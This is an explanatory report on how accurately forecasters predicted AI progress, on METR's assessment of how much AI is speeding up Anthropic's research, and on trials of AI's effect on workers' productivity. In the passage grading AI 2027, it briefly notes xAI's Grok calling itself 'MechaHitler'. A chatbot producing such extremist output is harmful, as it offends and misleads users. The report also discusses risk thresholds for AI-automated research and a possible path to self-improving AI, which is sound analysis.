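OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the programming test, the experts' forecast for 2030, just after they had answered. This five-year error is less dramatic than it sounds, because the test had only 15 problems at the time, as a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's report pointed out. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

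Researchers made their largest error about mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 of them when AI would solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of these problems, followed in November. Todd had also thought this unlikely, giving a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027. Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few to predict such progress, in a July 2025 forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

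Todd gives two reasons for these errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and many forecasters expected it to return at least partly to the older, slower trend. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that when a score is growing exponentially, a rise from 2% to 4% suggests a later rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did worse than an algorithm that extended current trends, and no better than one that assumed nothing would change.

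One group predicted AI test scores much more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored 421 volunteers' forecasts for the end of 2025. Most of the volunteers were fairly junior, and half expected HLMI by 2030.

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
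| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, tasks from hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were almost exact, and the one for SWE-bench Verified was too high, so forecasters don't always underestimate benchmark scores. They were much less accurate about events outside the benchmarks. Revenue grew almost fivefold in a year, while many of them had extrapolated growth of two to three times. The survey had also given them an outdated starting figure, but that explains only part of the error.

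### Grading AI 2027

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo checked the 2025 predictions in their own scenario, *AI 2027*. They calculated the pace of real events relative to the scenario, where 1x means on schedule and 0.5x means half as fast.

Company valuations show how such a multiplier works. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI actually reached $500 billion in October, after six months. The increase therefore took three times as long as in the scenario, a pace of about 0.33x.

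Other measures moved faster. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.5% in mid-2025, against a prediction of 85%. Averaging the measures by category gave roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. Averaging the 15 predictions directly would have given 75%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo rejected that method because seven of them were about computing power.

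In the scenario, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, which begins about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's speed, those 21 months become 32, so this period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought mid-2028 to mid-2030 more likely, because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down.

By August the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate to 70–90% (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). By the same arithmetic, the start would then fall between spring and autumn 2027. None of this tests the most important claim, that progress will speed up sharply once AI automates coding.

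The multiplier also depends on which projection the graders compare reality with. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04x the pace of a typical run of the group's April 2025 model that reached automated coding in March 2027. The same measurements showed growth at only 0.66x the pace of the curve the group had originally published, which contained an error.

Coding uplift, the measure closest to the scenario's central claim, is the hardest to grade. In February it was far behind schedule. One of the scenario's authors explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that uplift can't be observed directly and that its low score came mostly from a lower estimate of its starting level. In November Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was speeding up research enough to put reality five months ahead of the scenario. Coding uplift and the overall speed-up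 of research are different quantities, but the reversal within nine months shows how much this part of the grade depends on estimates.

Most of the scenario's descriptive predictions for 2025 were roughly right, with a few exceptions:

- The leading company was supposed to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The real lead among American companies was more like zero to two months.
- Advances in AI were supposed to be concentrated in helping with AI research. AI helped a lot with coding but not as much with the rest of that research.
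- Chatbots in public use were supposed to stop having incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. In July 2025, xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler", though users had partly prompted it.
- Workers were supposed to give coding agents instructions through chat programs such as Slack. Use of agents grew quickly, but not especially in that way.

The authors were grading their own work, and some readers objected. One asked on the AI Futures Project's blog how they could grade the claim about the leading company's lead without saying which company was ahead. Outsiders have also checked the predictions. In July, wingspan (2025) argued in *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* that agents were behind. Lifland mostly agreed, but explained that "mid 2025" had meant the end of August, which the scenario never made clear. Later, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that the predictions for August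 had essentially come true by the end of September. That is one month late after about five months, a pace of roughly 0.8x. So self-grading doesn't seem to have inflated the score, though these outside checks covered only the scenario's first few months.

### Who has been closest

Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most over the 18 months to October 2026, and AI researchers somewhat less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months. *AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts, though even it underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

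The AI Forecast Ledger found that only one of five settled predictions had come true, but this conflicts with Todd's finding less than it seems to. Todd measures how late leaders were and counts a delay of up to a year as a small error, while the Ledger marks a claim as missed whether it comes true a month late or never. The Ledger also deliberately selects the loudest claims, which are likely to be among the most extreme.

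A year's delay makes a six-month forecast wrong by a factor of three, and the same factor would mean a much longer delay for a longer forecast. Anthropic predicted powerful AI about two years ahead. If that prediction is off by up to the same factor as leaders' six-month forecasts, powerful AI would arrive between early 2027 and early 2031. Nobody has yet been able to test whether longer forecasts are off by the same factor, because few of them have come due.

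Almost all of these groups expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right. That is weak evidence for anyone's view of the long run, because someone who expects rapid growth from 2030 and someone who never expects it would both have predicted little change by 2026.

### Does a good record carry over to AGI or benefits?

The volunteers' results suggest that how accurately people forecast benchmarks has little to do with when they expect AGI. Epoch AI found that those who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later forecast 2025 about equally well. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. People can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about what the scores mean. According to Epoch AI, how to interpret the scores is a crucial difference between Lifland, who expects AGI soon, and Erdil,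 who has argued that it is decades away.

In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute similarly found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their views on the risk of human extinction and other long-run disasters. This is a reason to doubt that the most accurate short-range forecasters share any particular view of the distant future, though it doesn't test their AGI dates. The tournament's next large set of questions comes due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

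The same gap may soon matter for forecasts made by AI. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. No one yet knows how quickly they get worse as questions become less ordinary.

A long-range forecast can also fail because of a single wrong input. Cotra's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy estimated when there would be enough computing power to train transformative AI. According to a retrospective by Scott Alexander, quoted by a reader responding to Lifland and Kokotajlo, Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power each dollar would buy. But the report assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, the first rate multiplies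 efficiency by less than four and the second by more than 240. A check of only spending and chip prices would have missed this error.

There is even less evidence about the accuracy of forecasts of AI's benefits. Revenue is the only economic measure on which progress clearly beat expectations, and it doesn't measure how much customers benefit. Participants in an earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus underestimated benchmark progress but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators, according to an analysis by a researcher at Open Philanthropy.

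Forecasters in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about technologies that companies have to build and install. The median expert expected direct air capture plants to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The plants removed 0.01 million. The forecasters also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. These cases don't involve AI, but they suggest that factories, hospitals and power grids won't necessarily change faster than forecast just because software has.

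How accurate past forecasts appear also depends heavily on which claims a grader chooses and how strictly the grader reads them. The AI Forecast Ledger rejected Altman's claim that agents would join the workforce in 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo rated the claim that AIs "function more like employees" as fairly accurate for the same year.

Two evaluations of Aschenbrenner's essay disagree about its clearest mistake. *How did Leopold do?* picks his prediction of $100 billion in annual revenue by mid-2026, because the best figure at the time of grading was $60 billion. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* picks his prediction that open-source models would fade. Whether the revenue prediction was wrong depends on which companies are counted, since OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion by July.

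Finally, the misses are correlated. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon all improved largely because the same few models did, so a forecaster who underestimated those models would have been wrong on all three. That is closer to one mistake than to three, and if progress slowed, forecasts could turn out too high on all three.

The forecasters also influence one another. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how expected dates moved closer after OpenAI released its first reasoning models in late 2024, further away during 2025, and closer again at the start of 2026. Mowshowitz recounts that many of November's revisions responded to one METR report. An error in that report would therefore make many of the new dates wrong in the same direction.

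## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assume that AI already helps to build its successors, and that this help will keep growing. For each milestone, AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* estimates how long people would take to reach the next one without AI, and how many times faster research goes with AI's help, which it calls the "progress multiplier". If people alone would need ten years, a multiplier of 2 shortens the wait to five years and a multiplier of 10 shortens it to one.

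Experts who met in July 2025 at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, disagreed about how likely a sharp acceleration was. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, some observers saw AI's growing role in research as a step towards full automation, while others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Sixteen months later, METR published an assessment from inside an AI company.

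### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the data included scores for unreleased models, but METR neither asked for nor received access to those models.

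The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the ECI, Epoch AI's scale that combines results from multiple benchmarks. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5x to 2.8x, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are, the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x, and Brinsa notes that most of those versions fit the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gives 1.4x. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. In the second case, Anthropic's scores would be the better guide to real ability.

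*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that, judging by public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace hadn't changed. Newer, unreleased internal models make a lasting change more plausible. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well.

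METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though it thought factors besides AI probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) was not the cause. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI contributed, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

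Forecasters get from these two estimates to an AI-driven pace of 1.7x by counting only AI's share of the extra speed:

AI-driven pace = 1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

The next table repeats the calculation for METR's other estimates, and for an AI share of 50%.

| Estimate | Overall pace | AI-driven pace at an 80% share | AI-driven pace at a 50% share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main analysis | 1.9x | 1.7x | 1.5x |
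| 95% interval | 1.5x to 2.8x | 1.4x to 2.4x | 1.3x to 1.9x |
| Other assumptions about the benchmarks | 1.1x to 2.9x | 1.1x to 2.5x | 1.1x to 2.0x |
| All developers' models | 1.4x | 1.3x | 1.2x |

Tadepalli (2026) argues for a share below 50% in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. A company uses computing power to test researchers' ideas as well as to train its main models, so if AI helps researchers produce more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If both inputs quadruple, progress is four times as fast, but quadrupling labour alone would make it only 2.1 times as fast.

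Anthropic might not have wanted the extra computing power without AI's help, so one could still credit AI with the whole effect. But forecasters have to separate AI's help from computing power, because a company can run more copies of an AI researcher as soon as it has the chips, but it can't get more chips by copying them.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. According to METR, Anthropic said it removed most of the key evidence because the details could help other developers go faster. METR saw but couldn't describe evidence such as intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast algorithms are improving, and details of possible bottlenecks. The reasons for the 80% figure are also missing, so outsiders can argue about the benchmark trend but have to take AI's share of it largely on trust.

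METR disclosed several other limits on its independence. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety work and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access in future for criticising the redactions.

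Anthropic had a reason to report a large speedup, because it was preparing to sell shares, and a reason to report one below 2x, because its safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress due to AI. In August the company told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97x from one of the indicators in it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already passed the company's early warning threshold.

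This history makes it less likely that METR simply repeated a company's boast. It doesn't tell us whether the benchmarks measure the right thing.

### From the company's pace to its staff's

A claim that a company's models are improving twice as fast is much stronger than a claim that its researchers work twice as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains the difference in three steps. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version.

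1. Models improve because companies use more training compute and because better software gets more out of it. If training compute grows no faster than before, software has to provide all of the acceleration. Cotra estimates that doubling the overall pace takes software progress 2.5 to 3 times as fast. The arithmetic gives that range if software used to provide between half and two thirds of all progress. At half, for example, software progress has to triple, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.
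2. Software progress depends on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, labour has to grow by the square of the desired speed-up. Cotra widens the range for software to 2–3x to allow for uncertainty, so labour has to be worth 4 to 9 times as much.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and faster progress uses them up sooner. After several months at the new pace, AI's help has to be greater than it was at the start. Cotra's rough estimate is 10x.

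Cotra uses "10x" to mean that Anthropic's researchers get as much done in one day as they would if they had ten. The next table shows the first two steps worked in reverse.

| Speed-up of staff | Speed-up of software progress | Speed-up of the company's overall progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2x | 1.4x | 1.2x to 1.3x |
| 4x | 2x | 1.5x to 1.7x |
| 10x | 3.2x | 2.1x to 2.4x |

Staff who work twice as fast would therefore improve the company's models only 20–30% faster. This result depends on assuming that labour and experiments matter equally. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, the labour needed in step 2 falls from 4–9x to about 3.5–7.4x.

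### Surveys and counts of code

Before METR's assessment, most of the public evidence came from Anthropic's own staff. They reported working 20–40% faster in autumn 2025, and by the spring they reported a 4x speedup with Claude Mythos Preview. In October, staff voted with emoji in informal Slack polls, and on average they said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster.

Cotra notes that 12x is close to the estimate of 10x, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, so the match adds little evidence. People who say AI makes them 12 times faster may be thinking of the tasks they give it and forgetting the meetings and training runs, which take as long as before.

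In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt explained what the spring figure would mean if it applied to all of the staff's work. Anthropic would be as well off without its AI if its technical staff instead worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt thought so large an effect very unlikely. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress this year by only 1.15x to 1.3x, so METR's finding surprised even someone who follows the subject closely.

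In May, METR criticised an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic had used in a February report to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research. METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also cited its own research on how badly people judge AI's effect on their work. METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, because other evidence supported it. Anthropic had used the survey as evidence that AI wasn't yet doing very much, so unreliable surveys don't always make AI look more useful than it is.

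Counts of code don't rely on opinion, but they can overstate productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. The company called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since it measures quantity and not quality. Tom's Hardware, also citing company figures, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged and succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months.

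To see why eight times the code isn't eight times the research, suppose that coding takes half of a researcher's week and that AI doesn't help with the rest. If every project needs both kinds of work in fixed proportion, the total speed-up is:

speed-up = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / coding speed-up)

Coding eight times as fast gives 1.78x, and even infinitely fast coding gives only 2x.

But in that case researchers would have had no use for more than twice as much code, so they would not have produced it. Either much of Anthropic's new code does little for research, or code can partly replace other work. A researcher who can test ten ideas in an afternoon, for example, may spend less time thinking about which one to test. One of Anthropic's researchers told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to write, and now try far more of them.

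The table shows the results of applying a standard economic model, for inputs that can partly replace each other, to an eightfold rise in code. The calculation still assumes that coding used to take half the week and that AI helps with nothing else. It also assumes that the new code is as useful per line as the old and that researchers divide their time sensibly.

| How easily code replaces other work | Coding speed-up needed to produce 8x the code | Share of time now spent coding | Overall speed-up of staff |
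| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With difficulty | 23x | 17% | 2.7x |
| Moderately | 8x | 50% | 2.8x |
| Easily | 4.8x | 83% | 2.9x |

The overall speed-up hardly changes from row to row. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers soon have enough code and turn to that other work, so only an enormous gain in coding speed could explain eight times the code. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of their time coding, and a much smaller gain explains the same output.

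The quality of the code matters much more. In the middle row, the overall speed-up is the square root of the increase in useful code. If AI uses twice as many lines as a person for the same job, eight times as many lines amount to only four times as much useful code, and staff are 2x faster. If half of that remaining code is code nobody would have bothered to write by hand, the speed-up falls to 1.4x.

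The same calculation as before implies that staff who are 1.4 to 2.8 times faster would speed up the company's overall progress by about 1.1x to 1.5x. That is less than METR's estimate for October, but the code dates from the spring, and the calculation leaves out any help with reading, planning or analysing results. The counts therefore support the view that AI was already speeding up research by the spring, but they don't show that it had doubled the pace.

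### Will the acceleration compound?

The subtitle of Cotra's essay gives the most dramatic extrapolation: "If acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". To illustrate with invented numbers, that much progress could fit into a year if Anthropic were now progressing at twice the old pace, and each further year's worth of progress, measured at the old pace, doubled the speed again.

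| Years of progress at the old pace | Time needed if the pace stays at 2x | Time needed if each year's worth doubles the pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 9 months |
| 3 | 18 months | 10.5 months |
| 4 | 24 months | 11.3 months |
| 10 | 60 months | Just under 12 months |

In the last column, a decade of progress takes less than a year. Physical limits would eventually stop the process, but possibly not before AI had far surpassed human researchers. The result also depends heavily on how much progress it takes to double the pace. Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress in the year when its pace doubled. If every later doubling also takes two years' worth, a decade of progress takes about 23 months instead of just under 12.

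The doublings may also get harder. Cotra points out that each improvement takes more work to find than the last, so AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Progress speeds up further only if AI's contribution grows faster than the difficulty.

Tom Davidson, whose toy model the AI Futures Project used, is more cautious. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he treats the assessment as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating without more computing power. Better models have added much more research labour than he expected. That labour has roughly doubled the pace of progress without running short of compute for experiments, which rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks. A shortage could still appear later, when AI produces ideas much faster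 than the available chips can test them. Some improvements may also work only in larger models, and so would have to wait for larger training runs.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic removed some material, including METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks.

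Other readers think the faster pace has an ordinary cause and won't increase again. After METR's assessment, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in a running thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), that OpenAI's models had a very similar speedup in 2024. Their rate of improvement roughly doubled when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents weren't good enough then to be the cause. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Anthropic may have started large-scale training of this kind later.

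Other evidence gives this some support. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined in April, and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a program can check, and METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Models could therefore be improving twice as fast at such tasks but much more slowly at choosing a research question. METR considers the link to broader abilities uncertain.

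The new internal models count against a single jump, but nostalgebraist's explanation also predicts a lasting change, with scores rising in a steeper straight line after the break. METR's view that AI now causes most of the acceleration does contradict that explanation, but outsiders can't see the evidence for METR's view. Based on the public evidence, a one-time change in training methods could explain much of the benchmark trend, though it doesn't explain why METR's staff, who saw more, mostly came to a different conclusion.

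Scores over the next year could distinguish between the two explanations. If AI's help compounds, Anthropic's pace should rise well above 2x during 2027, even if its computing power grows no faster than before. If a change in training caused the speed-up, the pace should stay near 2x, or fall once the company can no longer increase its spending on reinforcement learning so quickly. OpenAI's scores offer another test, because its speed-up from reasoning models came in 2024. A second speed-up without faster growth in computing power would be hard to explain except by AI's help with research.

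Both tests need scores from unreleased models, since public releases can make a steady change look like a jump. They also need harder benchmarks, because Anthropic's models already score near the maximum on many existing ones. Finally, they need some tasks whose results only an expert can judge. If scores on those tasks stay flat while scores on the others accelerate, AI is improving quickly at work that programs can check but isn't yet close to replacing the people who decide what to work on.

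## What trials show about AI's effect on people's work

Most of the evidence from inside AI companies comes from benchmark trends and the staff's own estimates. Trials measure AI's help more directly and cover many more kinds of worker. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose who may use AI, or on which tasks. The two groups are then alike on average in skill, motivation and the difficulty of their work, so any difference in results too large to be chance comes from AI.

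Comparing people who chose to use AI with people who didn't is much less reliable than a trial. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company where the earliest adopters were producing far more than their colleagues before they had any AI tools. A simple comparison would have credited AI with that difference.

Even a perfect trial's results apply only to the people, tasks and tools in it. A trial that measures speed can't show whether the work was worth doing, or what happens when everyone in a company speeds up at once and work piles up at the next stage.

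### METR's 2025 trial

The best-known trial of AI at work found that AI slowed people down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a METR study, reports this trial of 16 experienced programmers who work on open-source software, which anyone can read and offer changes to. The programmers had contributed to their projects for five years on average, and the projects were large and mature, averaging 1.1 million lines of code.

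Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for each task. Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, they couldn't seem more productive by splitting one task into two or writing longer code. The 246 tasks took two hours on average, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models in early 2025.

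| Who | Change in time per task with AI |
| --- | --- |
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| The developers' forecast | −24% |
| The developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, but the developers believed afterwards that it had taken 80. Their estimate barely changed between the start and end of the trial, so experience with the tools hadn't corrected their impression.

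The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the trial only narrowly rules out no effect. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations, partly by labelling 143 hours of screen recordings. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer on the other nine. Many of the factors that seemed to matter were specific to this setting. For example, someone who has worked on the same code for five years has less to gain from an AI assistant that is new to it. The result therefore does not show that AI slows down programmers in general.

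### Why the follow-up was harder to run

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues' *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, February 2026) reports the results and explains why METR didn't trust them.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval | Equivalent speed |
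| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

These results are the source of the 1.04x to 1.2x that forecasters quote as METR's estimate of uplift. Both later intervals include zero, so on their own they don't establish that AI helped.

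METR thinks the true gain was larger, because the developers and tasks that AI helped most were missing from the trial (METR, 2026). Some developers declined to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber.

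Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten jobs. Seven would take 10 hours each without AI, and AI shortens them by 5%. The other three would take 20 hours each, but AI cuts that to two hours each. If the developer submits only the first seven, the trial finds a saving of 5%. Over all ten jobs, AI cuts the time from 130 hours to 72.5, a saving of 44%.

The real bias may have been much smaller. METR says that the selection affected a minority of developers and tasks. It had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave people another reason not to take part. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis of the same data, raised the estimated overall speed-up from about 6% to about 20% under assumptions chosen to favour a high estimate.

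The first trial already had some of this selection. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he had left out important or daunting tasks, as well as large, open-ended new projects, where AI might have helped more.

Other problems came from the way people now work with AI. Developers did something else while an agent worked on a task, so they could not say how long the agent's task had taken. Some did not finish all the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none.

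A refusal to work without AI is some evidence that AI helps, though the first trial showed that developers can be wrong about this. People can more easily misjudge a 20% saving than a cut from 20 hours to two. The problem that refusals create for trials will probably get worse as AI improves, since fewer people will agree to work without it. It is less serious when a trial randomises people other than those using the AI, as in a Swedish trial of AI in breast-cancer screening that randomised the women and not the radiologists.

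### How far people's own estimates can be trusted

After trials ran into difficulty, METR turned to cheaper methods, including an early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers such as engineers, researchers and founders. METR (2026) asked them separately about speed (how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more useful work they produced with it). The median answer was 3x for speed but 1.4x to 2x for value, depending on how the question was worded.

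The two can differ because AI changes which tasks people choose. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour that would have taken a week by hand. The speedup is large, but the researcher would not have built the dashboard without AI, and the project may hardly need it. People who report being three times as fast may be thinking mostly of such tasks.

Respondents also thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during METR's first trial, in which AI slowed participants down. The survey respondents and trial participants were different people doing different work, so both results could be right, but the contrast is a reason to be careful with the respondents' estimate of 2x for March 2026. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between felt and measured speed, reported the smallest gains of any group.

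METR examined the seven people whose answers implied at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

Records of what people did with AI avoid only some of these problems. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to read 5,305 transcripts from seven METR staff and estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Dividing these estimates by the time people actually spent gave time savings of 1.5x to 13x, depending on the person. The note treats these as soft upper limits and puts the true productivity gains substantially lower. The figures leave out work done without the agent and include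 tasks that nobody would have done by hand.

### Larger studies inside companies

Companies have run much larger trials than METR's, though mostly with older tools. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Each company gave a random subset of its developers an assistant that suggests code as they type. Across 4,867 developers, those who used it completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, which puts the 95% interval at roughly 6% to 46%. The range is wide even with thousands of developers because output varies so much between them that a moderate gain is hard to measure precisely.

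This result is compatible with METR's slowdown. Less experienced developers gained more in the company trials, while METR recruited experts working on code they knew well. The studies also measured different outcomes. Cui and colleagues counted completed tasks, a number people can raise by making each task smaller, but METR's design prevented this.

*Generative AI at Work* (2025), the best-known study of office work, found a similar pattern. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company as it introduced an AI tool that suggested replies during chats. The company gave agents access at different times, though not at random, so the economists could compare agents who had the tool with those still waiting for it. Agents with the tool resolved about 15% more problems an hour. MIT Sloan notes that the less experienced workers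 gained the most. The most experienced gained little, probably because the tool was trained partly on their own conversations and so suggested what they already knew.

If AI mainly brings beginners closer to experts' level, it can make a call centre more productive without improving on the best work people already do. This levelling effect may have been particular to the early tools. In a study by He and colleagues of a company whose developers used coding agents in 2025 and 2026, engineers at every level of seniority gained about the same amount, and managers who had written little code gained the most.

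Most studies of AI at work, including those of lawyers, consultants and writers, have found gains of 15% to 50% on particular tasks. Demirer, Musolff and Yang point out in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) that most of these estimates come from chatbots and autocomplete. There is much less evidence about office workers who use agents.

### What happens to the extra code

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the company that He and colleagues studied told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The measure was the number of pull requests, proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before accepting. The company paid for AI tools without limits and had many new projects, so He and colleagues regard the results as an upper bound for the industry. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

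The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they adopted it, then divided the change by the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed. For example, if an adopter's output rises 1.8-fold while those coworkers' output rises 1.2-fold, the estimated effect is 1.8 / 1.2 = 1.5x.

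The study's main estimate of AI's effect is 1.46x. The rest of the increase reached all developers at about the same time, in early 2026, and might have come from better models and automated reviewers or from something unrelated to AI. The effect on the company's output is therefore between about 1.5x and 2.09x. The tools were also not assigned at random. Two stricter methods gave gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, although they probably understate an effect that grows with use.

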